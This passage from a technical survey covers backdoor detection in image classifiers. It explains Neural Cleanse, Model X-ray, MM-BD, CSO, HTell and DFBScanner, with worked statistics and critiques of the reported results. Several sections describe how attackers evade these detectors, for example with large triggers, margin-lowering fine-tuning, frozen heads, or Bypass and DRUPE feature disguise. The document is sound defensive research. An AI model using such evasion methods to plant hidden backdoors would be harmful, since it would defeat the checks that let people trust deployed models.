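over a set of clean images x. Here f is the network, L is the loss when the desired label is k, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which lie between 0 and 1. The first term rewards changes that send the images to class k, and the second keeps the changed area small. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. The defender needs the network's weights and some clean images.

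This definition of size suits patches. A solid 3×3 patch has a size of 9. A pattern blended over a whole 32×32 image at 20% strength has a size of about 205, even though a person might find it harder to see.

After repeating the search for every class, the defender checks whether one mask is unusually small. Suppose the result for deer is 9, and the results for the other nine CIFAR-10 classes are 52, 60, 64, 66, 70, 74, 78, 85 and 95. The median is 68. The distances from the median have a median of their own, which is 9 in this example. Statisticians call this the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

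|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. For deer, the index is 59/13.3, or 4.4. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The class with a mask of 95 also has an index just above 2, but they would not flag it because its large mask means it is unusually hard to reach. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the deer value inflates it, leaving deer only about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean.

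### Shortcuts shorter than the trigger

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They trained four themselves, on digits, traffic signs and two collections of faces, using a white square as the trigger and poisoning 10–20% of the training images. The other two were face recognisers from an earlier attack, Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, compared with below 2 for the clean versions.

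The search often found a smaller pattern than the attacker's. The table compares the sizes of their masks.

| Network | Attacker's trigger | Pattern found |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

Every pattern found worked on more than 97.5% of images. In the two Trojan Attack networks, the pattern looked different from the original trigger and appeared in a different part of the image. But in all six networks, the pattern found activated the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor three to seven times as strongly as clean images did.

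A shortcut is therefore broader than the trigger that created it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes it as a "backdoor region" inside the target class's region of the network's internal feature space. Any change that moves inputs into this backdoor region works as a trigger, whether or not it resembles the attacker's pattern. Neural Cleanse finds one such change with a small mask, so a defender shouldn't expect it to recover the original trigger.

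### When the comparison between classes fails

The threshold of 2 is lenient for a network with many classes. If mask sizes were normally distributed and independent, about 2.3% of clean classes would be flagged. A clean ten-class network would have a one-in-five chance of at least one false flag, and a network with 1,283 classes, such as the YouTube Face network, would have about 29. The clean networks did better than this calculation suggests, but in the backdoored YouTube Face network, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 clean classes along with the target.

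Wang and colleagues consider such flags useful because the flagged classes really are easier to reach. That is reasonable if the user wants a network that resists all small changes, but the flags don't help a defender work out whether there was an attacker or which class the attacker chose.

An attacker can also make the target class less unusual by using a large trigger. On traffic signs, a white square larger than 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image, gave the target class a mask similar in size to those of clean classes. On YouTube Face, the method still detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a network that separates more classes seems to need larger changes to move all inputs into a clean class.

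Adding several target classes causes a different problem. When more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own triggers, the anomaly index became unreliable. The search still found a smaller mask for every target class than for any clean class, but small masks were now too common to stand out.

With a one-to-one attack, the inequality δₜ ≤ |T| need not hold, because the trigger may not change how the network classifies inputs from most classes. Li and colleagues explain that the network must respond to the source class's features as well as the trigger. Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes, and this worked for one such backdoor in a digit classifier. But with 43 classes, it requires 1,806 searches instead of 43.

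### Mapping a plane with Model X-ray

Neural Cleanse measures how far away the target region is, but not how large it is. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, estimate its size on flat slices through the input space, using only predicted labels. They adapted a plotting method that Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, had used to compare clean networks. The procedure is:

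1. Choose three clean images at random, such as a frog x₁, a ship x₂ and a dog x₃.
2. Take the plane that passes through them. Each point on it is an image x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁). The frog is at a = b = 0, the ship is at a = 1 and b = 0, and an equal blend of all three is at a = b = ⅓.
3. Lay a grid of 100×100 points over the plane, extending it well beyond the three images in every direction, and record the network's label at each point.
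4. Compute the share of the grid that each class occupies.
5. Repeat with 20 sets of three images and average the scores.

The whole test uses 60 clean images and 200,000 predictions. It took about 36 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network.

Su and colleagues compute two scores from the shares. The first, which they call ATS (areas dominated by triple samples), is the combined share of the three images' own classes. The other is the Rényi entropy of all the labels:

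RE = ln(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + p_c^α) / (1 − α)

where pₖ is the share of class k, c is the number of classes, and α is 10. Low values of either score are suspicious. These two invented plots show how the scores work:

| | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 25% | 5% |
| Ship | 25% | 5% |
| Dog | 25% | 5% |
| Deer | 25% | 85% |
| ATS | 75% | 15% |
| Rényi entropy | 1.39 | 0.18 |

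For the backdoored network, 0.85¹⁰ is 0.197 and the other three terms are almost zero, so the entropy is −ln(0.197)/9, or 0.18. For the clean network, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39.

Because the shares are raised to the tenth power, the entropy depends almost entirely on the largest one. When one class is clearly ahead, the entropy is close to −(10/9) ln p, where p is that class's share. Su and colleagues' alarm threshold of 0.873 for CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to one class covering roughly 46% of the plot. For traffic signs, which have 43 classes, the threshold of 2.040 corresponds to about 16%.

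ATS depends on which images the defender picks. If one of the three is a deer, the deer area counts towards the score, which can then be high despite the backdoor. The entropy avoids this problem because it ignores the classes of the three images. It also helps identify the target class, which usually has the largest share. In some backdoored networks, the target class covered 80–90% of the plots on average.

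### Results across attacks

Su and colleagues tested four combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, they used 20 clean networks and 20 backdoored networks for each of seven attacks, 160 in total. The attacks included a patch, a sample-specific trigger and several barely visible patterns. For attacks that work through training data, they poisoned 10% of the images. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven attacks, followed by the lowest.

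| Dataset | Architecture | Rényi entropy | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 0.890 (0.740) | 0.892 (0.747) |
| German traffic signs | MobileNet-V3 | 0.985 (0.942) | 0.978 (0.902) |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-34 | 0.911 (0.746) | 0.980 (0.900) |
| ImageNet-10 | Vision transformer | 0.879 (0.725) | 0.944 (0.861) |

The paper's own summary gives the last of these minimums as 0.878, overlooking its score of 0.861 for the sample-specific trigger.

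These are good results for a test that uses only labels, and they cover convolutional networks as well as a transformer. Some of the detections were easy, though, because LIRA, an attack that learns an invisible trigger, badly damaged the networks. Their average accuracy on clean images was 12.9% on traffic signs and 15.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.4% and 71.2% for clean networks, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed them. Leaving out LIRA lowers the detection averages for the first three datasets by less than 0.02, so these easy cases don't explain the overall result.

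Su and colleagues also tested ready-made networks from the BackdoorBench collection, using fixed thresholds. The method classified 87.5% of them correctly on CIFAR-10, 93.75% on traffic signs and 100% on CIFAR-100. Those percentages match 14, 15 and 16 correct classifications out of 16, so the test was probably small.

Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 20% on CIFAR-10 made detection easier. This fits the idea that a trigger changes the regions more when the network has learned it better, and some of the attacks were weaker at 1%. The experiment doesn't show whether the target region grows because the network has learned the trigger or because more training images carry the target label.

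The mapping from source to target classes also affected the scores. Su and colleagues trained ten networks with a patch backdoor for each mapping and obtained these AUROCs:

| Source classes | Target classes | Rényi entropy | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.824 | 0.967 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.829 | 0.862 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.839 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.638 | 0.862 |
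| 10 | 10 | 0.423 | 0.746 |

The entropy performs worst when every class is a target, because nothing then makes a single class dominate. ATS performs better because the areas of the three images' classes can shrink whichever classes replace them. Su and colleagues describe detection of one-to-one attacks as precise, which overstates scores of 0.829 and 0.862. It is still notable that a backdoor meant for one class leaves any trace in planes drawn through images of other classes. This may be because a one-to-one trigger also affects other classes: Yang and colleagues found that one redirected about half of the images from them.

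### Warping and blended triggers

In networks with the WaNet backdoor, which is triggered by warping an image, one of the signs is reversed, and the three images' classes covered more of the plot than in clean networks. Su and colleagues note that ATS can still distinguish the two kinds of network. But their decision rule flags only low scores, so a WaNet network would appear especially clean. A defender could flag unusually high scores too, but this would cause more false alarms. The researchers suggest that WaNet makes the network more robust on clean images, which would enlarge those images' regions.

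Blended triggers can escape the entropy test. Su and colleagues suggest that blending creates no shortcut because networks have redundant capacity. This is hard to accept as stated, because a working blended trigger is itself a single change that sends many inputs to the target class. The shortcut may be long by Neural Cleanse's measure, or it may run in a direction that the plotted planes rarely include. If the direction is the reason, these planes may not show shortcuts at all.

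### What a two-dimensional slice can show

Su and colleagues explain their plots partly by the shortcut hypothesis. They argue that in a backdoored network, even a small move away from a clean image can lead into the target region. They also cite Rajabi and colleagues' finding that triggered images lie far from the boundary, which suggests that the target region is large.

The size of the plots makes the first explanation doubtful. Su and colleagues extended the axes by a factor of five, so the triangle between the three images takes up roughly 1% of the plot or less. Most grid points are not realistic images. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the frog image and 150 in the ship image, its value at a = 5 and b = 0 is 350, above the maximum of 255. For three of the attacks, the unusual pattern appeared over a larger range, and the entropy test worked better when they extended the plots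 further. Their scores therefore mainly measure how much space the target class occupies far from the data, and provide little information about how close the boundary is to a clean image.

The direction of the planes also matters. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, projecting any given direction onto a random plane keeps on average only 2/3,072 of its squared length. At most about 2.6% of a typical move within the plane would then be along the trigger. Planes through real images may contain even less of the trigger's direction, because they are spanned by differences between clean images, and the most effective triggers use directions in which clean images hardly vary.

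In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) provide some evidence for this from clean networks. They found 200 directions in which the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network was strongly curved near many different images. The network was much more sensitive to noise in those directions than in the others. The table shows how much of the length of various changes lay within the 200 directions.

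| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Moving from one clean image towards another therefore changes the image even less along the sensitive directions than random noise does. Fawzi and colleagues didn't study backdoors, so the trigger's direction might not be one of these 200. But their results suggest that a plane through three clean images is a poor place to look for a narrow shortcut.

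The noise experiments may offer a better explanation for the enlarged target area. Points far out on the plane are strange inputs, and Erichson and colleagues found that backdoored networks tend to assign strange inputs to the target class. If the toy model of that effect is right, a large move in almost any direction could make the network more likely to choose deer, even if the move contains little of the trigger. Su and colleagues don't test this, but could by plotting each class's share against the distance from the three images.

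Clean networks also predict some classes more often than others far from the data. Somepalli and colleagues scrambled the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and plotted planes through the scrambled images. The regions were large and smooth, with labels such as "frog" and "bird", although the images showed nothing recognisable. They therefore kept their own plots close to the triangle between real images, whereas Su and colleagues deliberately extended theirs further out.

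Somepalli and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently smooth network gives nearly the same output on most images of random pixels. Let n be the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and let f be a network output between 0 and 1. If

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, then f is within t of its median value with probability at least

1 − L · exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

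For n = 3,072, L = 5 and t = 0.1, this probability is above 99.9%. L = 5 means that changing every pixel by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.5. Networks vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations may have a much larger L, and for L = 30 the formula gives no guarantee. The theorem shows why one class can dominate a high-dimensional space without a backdoor, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in real networks.

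A network's architecture influences which classes appear in a map of its class regions. When Somepalli and colleagues trained seven architectures on CIFAR-10 and mapped the class regions on the same plane, vision transformers consistently had an "automobile" region that convolutional networks lacked. Training the same architecture again produced similar but not identical maps. Two ResNet-18s assigned the same class to about 84% of points, and two vision transformers to about 75%. A defender therefore needs clean networks of the same architecture to know what a normal map looks like.

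Wrong training labels can also change the class regions. With 20% of the training labels randomly wrong, a ResNet-18 with just enough capacity to fit its training data had fragmented regions. The regions became smooth again in wider networks. Su and colleagues compared backdoored networks only with networks trained on clean labels, so wrong labels, rather than a trigger, could have caused some of the distortion they saw.

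A slice can also make one region look like several. In each of three experiments on an ImageNet classifier, Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of points with the same predicted label and always found a path between the two points that stayed inside the class. A straight line between two real images of the same class stayed inside about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more images usually left the region. Two separate patches of "deer" on a plot may therefore be parts of one region that connects outside the plane. The share of the plane that each class occupies is still a valid measurement, but counting the patches or judging their shapes would be misleading.

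### Measuring the target region inside the network

A defender with access to the network's internal features can estimate the size of a class's region without choosing a plane. In one variant of HTell, Yu and colleagues measure the share of random features that the network's head assigns to each class. If the head assigns 7,000 of 10,000 features to deer, deer occupies about 70% of the feature space, weighted by how often the random generator samples each part.

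This simple share detected 96.49% of backdoored networks, with a false positive rate of 4.9%. Averaging the class probabilities instead detected 98.99%, with a false positive rate of 5.2%. The result is the strongest evidence that the target class usually takes up more space in a backdoored network, because it covers many attacks and doesn't depend on a few slices. But it concerns the space of internal features, and a class could occupy most of that space and still be rare among possible images, since the earlier layers may never produce many of the features that the generator samples.

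*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tests for a related change in object detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture. An object detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards duplicates. The method counts the boxes in each class before the duplicates are discarded and raises an alarm if the distribution has shifted too far. Unequal class sizes in the training data can also shift the distribution, so the defender has to allow for them.

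A backdoor often enlarges the target class's region in the head, but the attack can work without this. Yu and colleagues trained clean networks, froze their heads, and then planted backdoors by changing only the earlier layers. These layers learned to move triggered images into the target class's existing region. The attack success rate did not fall, and clean accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. When the researchers fed random features into the last block of the earlier layers instead of the head, the rates rose to 92.1% and 89.3%, so the backdoor had left a similar sign one stage earlier in the network.

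## Marks left on the target class

The size of a class's region does not show the margin by which the network chooses that class inside it. A network might classify most of the input space as "deer" by a narrow margin, or a small part of it by a very large one. Wang and colleagues' detector, MM-BD, tests for a very large margin.

### Why a repeated trigger produces a large margin

Take a network with a linear last layer, which computes the logit of class k from the features h and the weights w_k. Suppose training has reached a patched frog with the label "deer". The network currently gives frog a probability of 0.90, deer 0.06 and the other classes 0.04 in total. With the usual cross-entropy loss and a learning rate η, one training step changes the weights by

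change in w_deer = +η · (1 − 0.06) · h

change in w_frog = −η · 0.90 · h

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the first of these updates to explain why a backdoor leaves traces in the last layer. The second update follows from the same loss.

The features h describe both the frog and the patch. Clean frogs later in training restore the frog class's weights on frog features, but they carry no patch, so they don't restore the weights on patch features. If the next altered image is a patched ship, it raises the deer weights on patch features again and lowers the ship weights. After many such steps, the patch features raise the deer score and lower the scores of the other nine classes.

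Wang and colleagues point out that the images of an ordinary class vary a great deal. A bird class, for instance, may contain several species, photographed from different angles and in different light. But the trigger is the same in every altered image, so the network overfits to it. Wang and colleagues call the two effects on the logits boosting and suppression.

One experiment on suppression compared a clean CIFAR-10 network with one that had a single-pixel backdoor targeting deer. In each network, a search found the input with the highest deer logit. At that input, the other logits were much lower in the backdoored network than in the clean one, although the search had not tried to lower them. The backdoor had only one source class, so the suppression had spread beyond the class that the attacker meant to redirect. This experiment covered only one pair of networks, but a simulation with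 three classes and two input dimensions gave similar results. In the simulation, the target class had an abnormally large maximum margin after training with 10 poisoned points, and the abnormality was more obvious with 100.

In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues tested where the boost comes from by limiting how active the neurons in three early layers could become. They set the limits as low as they could without much loss of clean accuracy. This reduced the success rate of an all-to-one patch attack from 99.9% to 1.8%, which suggests that the patch works through a few unusually active neurons. With the same treatment, a faint chessboard trigger still had a success rate of 99.5%. MM-BD detects most chessboard backdoors on CIFAR-10, so a large margin does not require a few unusually active neurons. The chessboard changes each pixel by at most 3 on a scale of 255 and seems to slightly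 change the activity of many neurons.

### The 2τ derivation and its limits

Wang and colleagues also give a short derivation for a linear classifier, in which the logit of class k is w_k · x. They assume that the trained classifier gets every training image right with a margin of at least τ. Let x be a clean image from source class s. The attacker adds a trigger v and gives the result the label t. Both images are in the training set, so

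clean image: w_s · x − w_t · x ≥ τ

triggered image: w_t · (x + v) − w_s · (x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves

w_t · v − w_s · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to cancel the image's margin for its true class and then build an equal margin for the target. The trigger alone therefore favours the target class over the source class by at least 2τ, whereas a clean training image is only guaranteed a margin of τ.

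The algebra is correct, but it compares two lower bounds, so a clean class could still have a margin of 5τ somewhere in the input space. Manoj and Blum's two-point example shows how this can happen. Clean cats are at (−1, 0), clean deer at (1, 0) and triggered cats at (−1, 1), and the deer margin is x₁ + wx₂. For τ = 1, w must be at least 2, which agrees with the derivation. Here w = 2 and x₁ ranges from −1 to 1.

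| Range of x₂ | Largest deer margin | Largest cat margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3, at (1, 1) | 1, at (−1, 0) |
| −1 to 1 | 3, at (1, 1) | 3, at (−1, −1) |

In the second row the backdoor is just as strong, but the two maximum margins are equal. In a linear classifier, the opposite of the trigger lowers the score for deer, the target class, so an optimiser can use it to produce a large margin for cat. A deep network need not have this symmetry. If a unit detects the patch and outputs zero for everything else, the optimiser can't use that unit to lower the deer score. The statistic may therefore work partly because real networks are nonlinear, which the derivation leaves out.

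The derivation has two further gaps. It assumes an additive trigger, but a patch replaces pixels, so the change it makes differs from image to image. The derivation also bounds only the target's lead over a source class. This bounds the margin in an all-to-one attack, where every other class is a source, but in a one-to-one attack a third class could still have a high logit on the trigger.

### How MM-BD tests a network

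The procedure needs the network's weights but no images:

1. Start from an image whose pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of one class's margin with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels in the direction that raises the margin. Bring any value outside the range back to 0 or 1. Repeat until the margin almost stops growing.
3. Do this from 30 random starts and keep the largest margin. This is the class's maximum margin statistic.
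4. Repeat for every class. Set aside the largest statistic, r_max, and fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, to the others.
5. Compute a p-value, and report a backdoor if it is below 0.05. The class with the largest statistic is the suspected target.

The p-value is

p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K − 1)

where K is the number of classes and H₀(r) is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below r. The exponent corrects for having picked out the largest of several values, which will be fairly high even in a clean network.

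Suppose a ten-class network has its largest margin for deer. If that margin is above 99.9% of the fitted distribution, then p = 1 − 0.999⁹ = 0.009 and MM-BD flags the network. If it is above only 99%, then p = 1 − 0.99⁹ = 0.086 and MM-BD does not flag it. To be flagged, a network's largest margin must be above about 99.4% of the distribution with ten classes, and about 99.97% with 200.

The search has to maximise the margin rather than the class's logit alone. When Wang and colleagues maximised only the logit of "plunger" in a clean network with 200 classes, the logit of "drumstick" rose almost as much, presumably because the two objects look alike. Classes that resembled another class therefore had small margins, and a class that didn't could be mistaken for a backdoor target.

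The p-value is approximate because, with ten classes, the distribution is fitted to only nine margins. Leaving out the largest margin also makes the fitted distribution too narrow when there is no backdoor, which makes false alarms more likely. If clean margins followed an exponential distribution, a special case of the Gamma, and the defender estimated its scale from the nine smaller values, the nominal 5% test would flag about 17% of clean networks.

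### What MM-BD detected

Wang and colleagues tested five triggers: a patch of random colours, a patch of a single colour, a faint patch, a change to one pixel, and the chessboard. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of the ImageNet photo collection. The range in the fourth column runs from the attack MM-BD detected least often to the one it detected most often.

| Data | Classes | Clean networks flagged | Backdoors detected | Time per network |
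|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 of 30 | 77–100% | 27 s |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 3 of 30 | 73–100% | 37 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0 of 30 | 90–100% | 115 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 503 s |

The CIFAR-100 row covers three triggers, and the TinyImageNet row covers only one. The paper's appendix adds the chessboard trigger on CIFAR-100, which MM-BD found in only six of ten networks. Even so, no competing method did as well across all the triggers. Neural Cleanse found at least 93% of the random-colour patches on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged 13 of the 30 clean networks and took about eleven times as long as MM-BD.

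On CIFAR-10, MM-BD found 98% of the backdoors on average when every other class was a source, and 85% when there was only one source class. One would expect this difference from the weight updates described above. If the attacker adds the patch only to frog images, training mainly lowers the frog class's weights on the patch features, and the other classes keep more of their weight on those features.

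Detection also depended on how well the network had learned the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested a clean-label attack at four increasing poisoning rates. The attack succeeded 11%, 65%, 88% and 94% of the time, and MM-BD found one, six, eight and ten of the ten backdoors, respectively. It also found all ten warping backdoors and eight of ten sample-specific ones, although neither kind of trigger repeats the same pixels across images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to features that the triggered images still share inside the network.

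On CIFAR-10, tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 cut the false positive rate from 11.3% to zero, but also cut the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%. A defender without clean networks cannot know that 0.005 is the right choice.

The test as designed fails against all-to-all attacks, because every class is a target and no clean classes remain for comparison. The statistic is still informative if the defender can compare it with values from clean networks. In ten all-to-all attacks, it separated target classes from the classes of clean networks almost perfectly.

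A large margin can have causes other than a backdoor. MM-BD wrongly flagged clean networks when the training set contained far more trucks than anything else. Poisoning adds images to the target class, so class size might have explained the whole effect. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues trained a backdoored network on exactly 4,000 images per class, and the p-value was still about 3 × 10⁻⁷. They also trained a clean network with an extra reward for a large truck margin. It had normal accuracy and a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, so a tiny p-value does not prove an attack.

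An attacker who controls training can lower the target's maximum margin and raise those of the other classes, as Wang and colleagues did by fine-tuning a backdoored network. The attack still worked on 96% of triggered images, clean accuracy was 88.75%, and the p-value rose to 0.34. One pass through the data took nearly 11 hours, compared with 35 minutes for an entire normal training run. They count the extra time as a protection, but a serious attacker could easily spend it.

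### Clean classes with distinctive features

Ordinary features can repeat from image to image, just as a trigger does. If nearly all ships appear against blue water, the network can rely on the water and reach a large margin for "ship" without any attack. Wang and colleagues call the extreme case an intrinsic backdoor and say telling it apart from a planted one is an open problem. They suspect intrinsic backdoors explain their weaker results on three-dimensional point clouds, where MM-BD flagged two of ten clean networks and missed three of ten backdoored ones.

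A detector may mistake a distinctive clean class, such as ship, for a target class when the network is clean. If the network is backdoored and the target is deer, ship's large margin may make deer's margin look normal.

In December 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed a correction called class subspace orthogonalization, or CSO. The target class gets its large margin from both the trigger and its own ordinary features, while a clean class gets its margin only from ordinary features. CSO therefore repeats the search while penalising inputs that resemble the class being tested.

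Suppose that in a small linear model, the deer logit has a weight of 3 on antlers and 2 on the patch, and the ship logit has a weight of 5 on water. For inputs of length 1, each logit's largest possible value is the length of its weight vector.

| Class | Any input allowed | Class's own features forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deer (target) | √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 | 2 |
| Ship (clean) | 5 | 0 |

Without the restriction, ship looks more suspicious than deer. With it, only deer has anything left.

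Yang and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers in which each clean class's weights are a sum of its own training images. This assumption does not generally hold for the multiclass perceptron, which they cite as an example, because its standard training rule also subtracts images that the classifier wrongly assigned to the class. The strict version of the restriction forbids every direction in which a class's training images vary. On CIFAR-10 this could leave nothing to search, because each class has 5,000 training images in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

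The practical method is a softer version that works on the features from the last convolutional layer. For each class k, it uses about ten clean images to learn a mask. As in BAN, the mask separates the features needed for recognition from the rest, but every class has its own mask and there is no penalty on the mask's size. CSO then searches for the input x that maximises

margin of class k at x − λ · C(x)

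where C(x) is the average cosine similarity between the features of x and the masked features of the clean images. It counts negative similarities as zero, so the search gains nothing from finding the opposite of a deer. When Yang and colleagues removed this rule, detection of a patch backdoor fell from 96% to 70%.

### Gains from CSO, and the attacks that stay hard

The tests used the lowest poisoning rates at which each attack worked well, between 0.1% and 5% on CIFAR-10. These are the percentages of correct detections with ResNet-18 networks:

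| Trigger | All-to-one, MM-BD | All-to-one, with CSO | One-to-one, MM-BD | One-to-one, with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 82 | 92 | 66 | 96 |
| Chessboard | 100 | 100 | 32 | 78 |
| Single pixel | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Faint patch | 98 | 100 | 52 | 84 |
| Warping | 90 | 88 | 0 | 20 |
| Sample-specific | 76 | 84 | 10 | 48 |
| Reduced colours | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The networks for the last three rows used PreActResNet-18, a similar architecture. CSO also raised detection of a clean-label attack from 30% to 76% and cut the false positive rate from 14% to 4%. False positives fell from 24% to 14% on traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet. These false positive rates are imprecise because each dataset had only ten clean networks, but all three fell.

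The improvement is largest for one-to-one attacks, where the suppression of other classes is weakest. The margin still matters after the correction, since a version of CSO that maximised the logit alone found 88% of the one-to-one patch backdoors, compared with 96% for CSO itself.

CSO worked about as well with five clean images per class as with ten, but with only one it wrongly flagged 30% of the tests on clean networks. Mislabelling 30% of the images lowered its detection of one-to-one patches only from 96% to 90%.

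Low poisoning rates cause some of the remaining failures. At a poisoning rate of 10%, MM-BD with CSO found between 88% and 100% of the all-to-one backdoors with warping, sample-specific, clean-label and reduced-colour triggers. Other attacks are hard to detect for different reasons. The mixed-label attack, which adds correctly labelled triggered images from non-source classes, lowered detection of the one-to-one patch to 70%, and to 46% when it added three correctly labelled images for each mislabelled one. For a vision transformer, detection of the mixed-label patch was 20%.

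Attacks that disguise the trigger's features are also hard to detect. Bypass trains the network to make triggered and clean images look alike internally, and DRUPE does something similar in a pretrained feature extractor. CSO raised detection from 0% to 40% for Bypass and from 4% to 60% for DRUPE. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger pushes images towards the target class's features, detection rose from 16% to 56%.

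CSO may miss some backdoors because it suppresses the trigger along with the class's own features when the two are similar, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues measured the similarity at a late layer as 0.58 for the sample-specific trigger and 0.63 for the reduced-colour trigger, compared with 0.21 to 0.33 for six others. When they built triggers from pieces of a dog's face, with "dog" as the target class, the similarity reached 0.64, yet CSO still found 90% of those backdoors. Working on only one source class is also not enough for a trigger to escape detection. The one-to-one warping trigger redirected just 4% of images from other classes, but so did a mixed-label single-pixel trigger that CSO detected 94% of the time.

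### Starting the search inside the network

*No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi et al., 2025) modifies MM-BD for the Rayan AI Contest, which Sharif University of Technology hosted. Contestants had to classify networks as clean or backdoored using the networks' weights and a set of clean images 1% the size of the training data. The attacks included label-consistent and sample-specific triggers.

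MM-BD reached about 60% accuracy on this task. Nafisi and colleagues moved the search from the pixels to the output of an early block of the network. They ran clean images through that block, then optimised the resulting activations to maximise the network's confidence in one class. Real images worked better as starting points than random ones, and enlarging them to 128×128 pixels also helped. They then gave each class a confidence score, with a penalty if other classes were also active.

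The final step resembles MM-BD's. The detector sets aside the largest score, fits an exponential distribution to the rest, and flags the network if the largest score's p-value under that distribution is below 0.08. It had an accuracy of 78% and came second in the contest's backdoor task. That figure combines missed backdoors and false alarms, so it does not give the false-alarm rate on clean networks.

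The p-value cutoff in this test is better understood as a threshold that happened to work than as a literal probability. If the exponential distribution starts at zero, a p-value below 0.08 means that the largest score is more than about 2.5 times the average of the others. If ten clean classes had independent exponential scores, this would happen about 84% of the time. Nafisi and colleagues chose the exponential because, of all the distributions they tried, it best separated clean from backdoored networks, a comparison that required networks whose status they already knew.

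### Inspecting only the last layers

MM-BD and its variants run a separate search for every class. Two methods from May 2026 avoid this by examining only the end of the network. Their starting point is a condition for a successful attack. If the trigger shifts the features of an image from h to h + δ, the target class t beats another class j when

(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0

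For an image of a frog, the first term is strongly negative when j is "frog". Training compensates through the weights in some networks and through the bias in others. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, for example, the target class had the largest bias but not unusually large weights, so a detector that checks only the average weight would miss the backdoor.

HTell, the detector that feeds random features to the head, avoids the problem by measuring the combined effect of these changes. Its detection rate of 99.03% and false positive rate of 2.11% depend on matching the random features to the network. Uniform numbers generally suit networks whose features are never negative. For features that can be negative, Yu and colleagues use Gaussian noise wide enough to cover the range the network produces. Using Gaussian noise on ResNet-18 lowered detection from 99.1% to 81.3% and raised the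 false positive rate from 1.1% to 8.2%. Using uniform numbers on EfficientNet, whose features can be negative, lowered detection from 96.8% to 62.5%.

HTell identifies the target class by its high average probability, so it needs a different rule when no class has an unusually high average. For all-to-all and clean-label attacks, Yu and colleagues compare the whole list of class averages with the typical list from clean networks. This variant detects backdoors but does not identify the target class. In the all-to-all test, it found 693 of 700 backdoors and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean networks. In the clean-label test, it found 86 of 88 backdoors and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean networks.

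DFBScanner, the method in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, reads the last layer's weights and biases without running the network and computes up to 62 indicators for each class. These include the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the bias, and how much the vector's direction differs from those of other classes. Some indicators measure how far a class is from the average or from the middle half of the classes. Yu and colleagues select the indicators that work best for each combination of architecture and dataset.

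DFBScanner scores each class by averaging the selected indicators. It then uses cosine similarity to compare the list of scores with the average list from clean networks. If the similarity is too low, it reports a backdoor and names the class with the highest score as the target. Combining indicators helps most when there are few classes. The best single indicator identified the target in 94% of backdoored traffic-sign networks but 67% of those trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

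On a test set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of backdoors with a false positive rate of 0.95%, the figures given in the paper's abstract. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, it detected 97.22%, but the false positive rate was 4.19%, which is the better guide for users. Detection was weakest for two CIFAR-10 architectures, at 80% for VGG-16 and 66% for a small convolutional network. Both end in several fully connected layers, and the researchers think these spread the backdoor's trace beyond the last layer.

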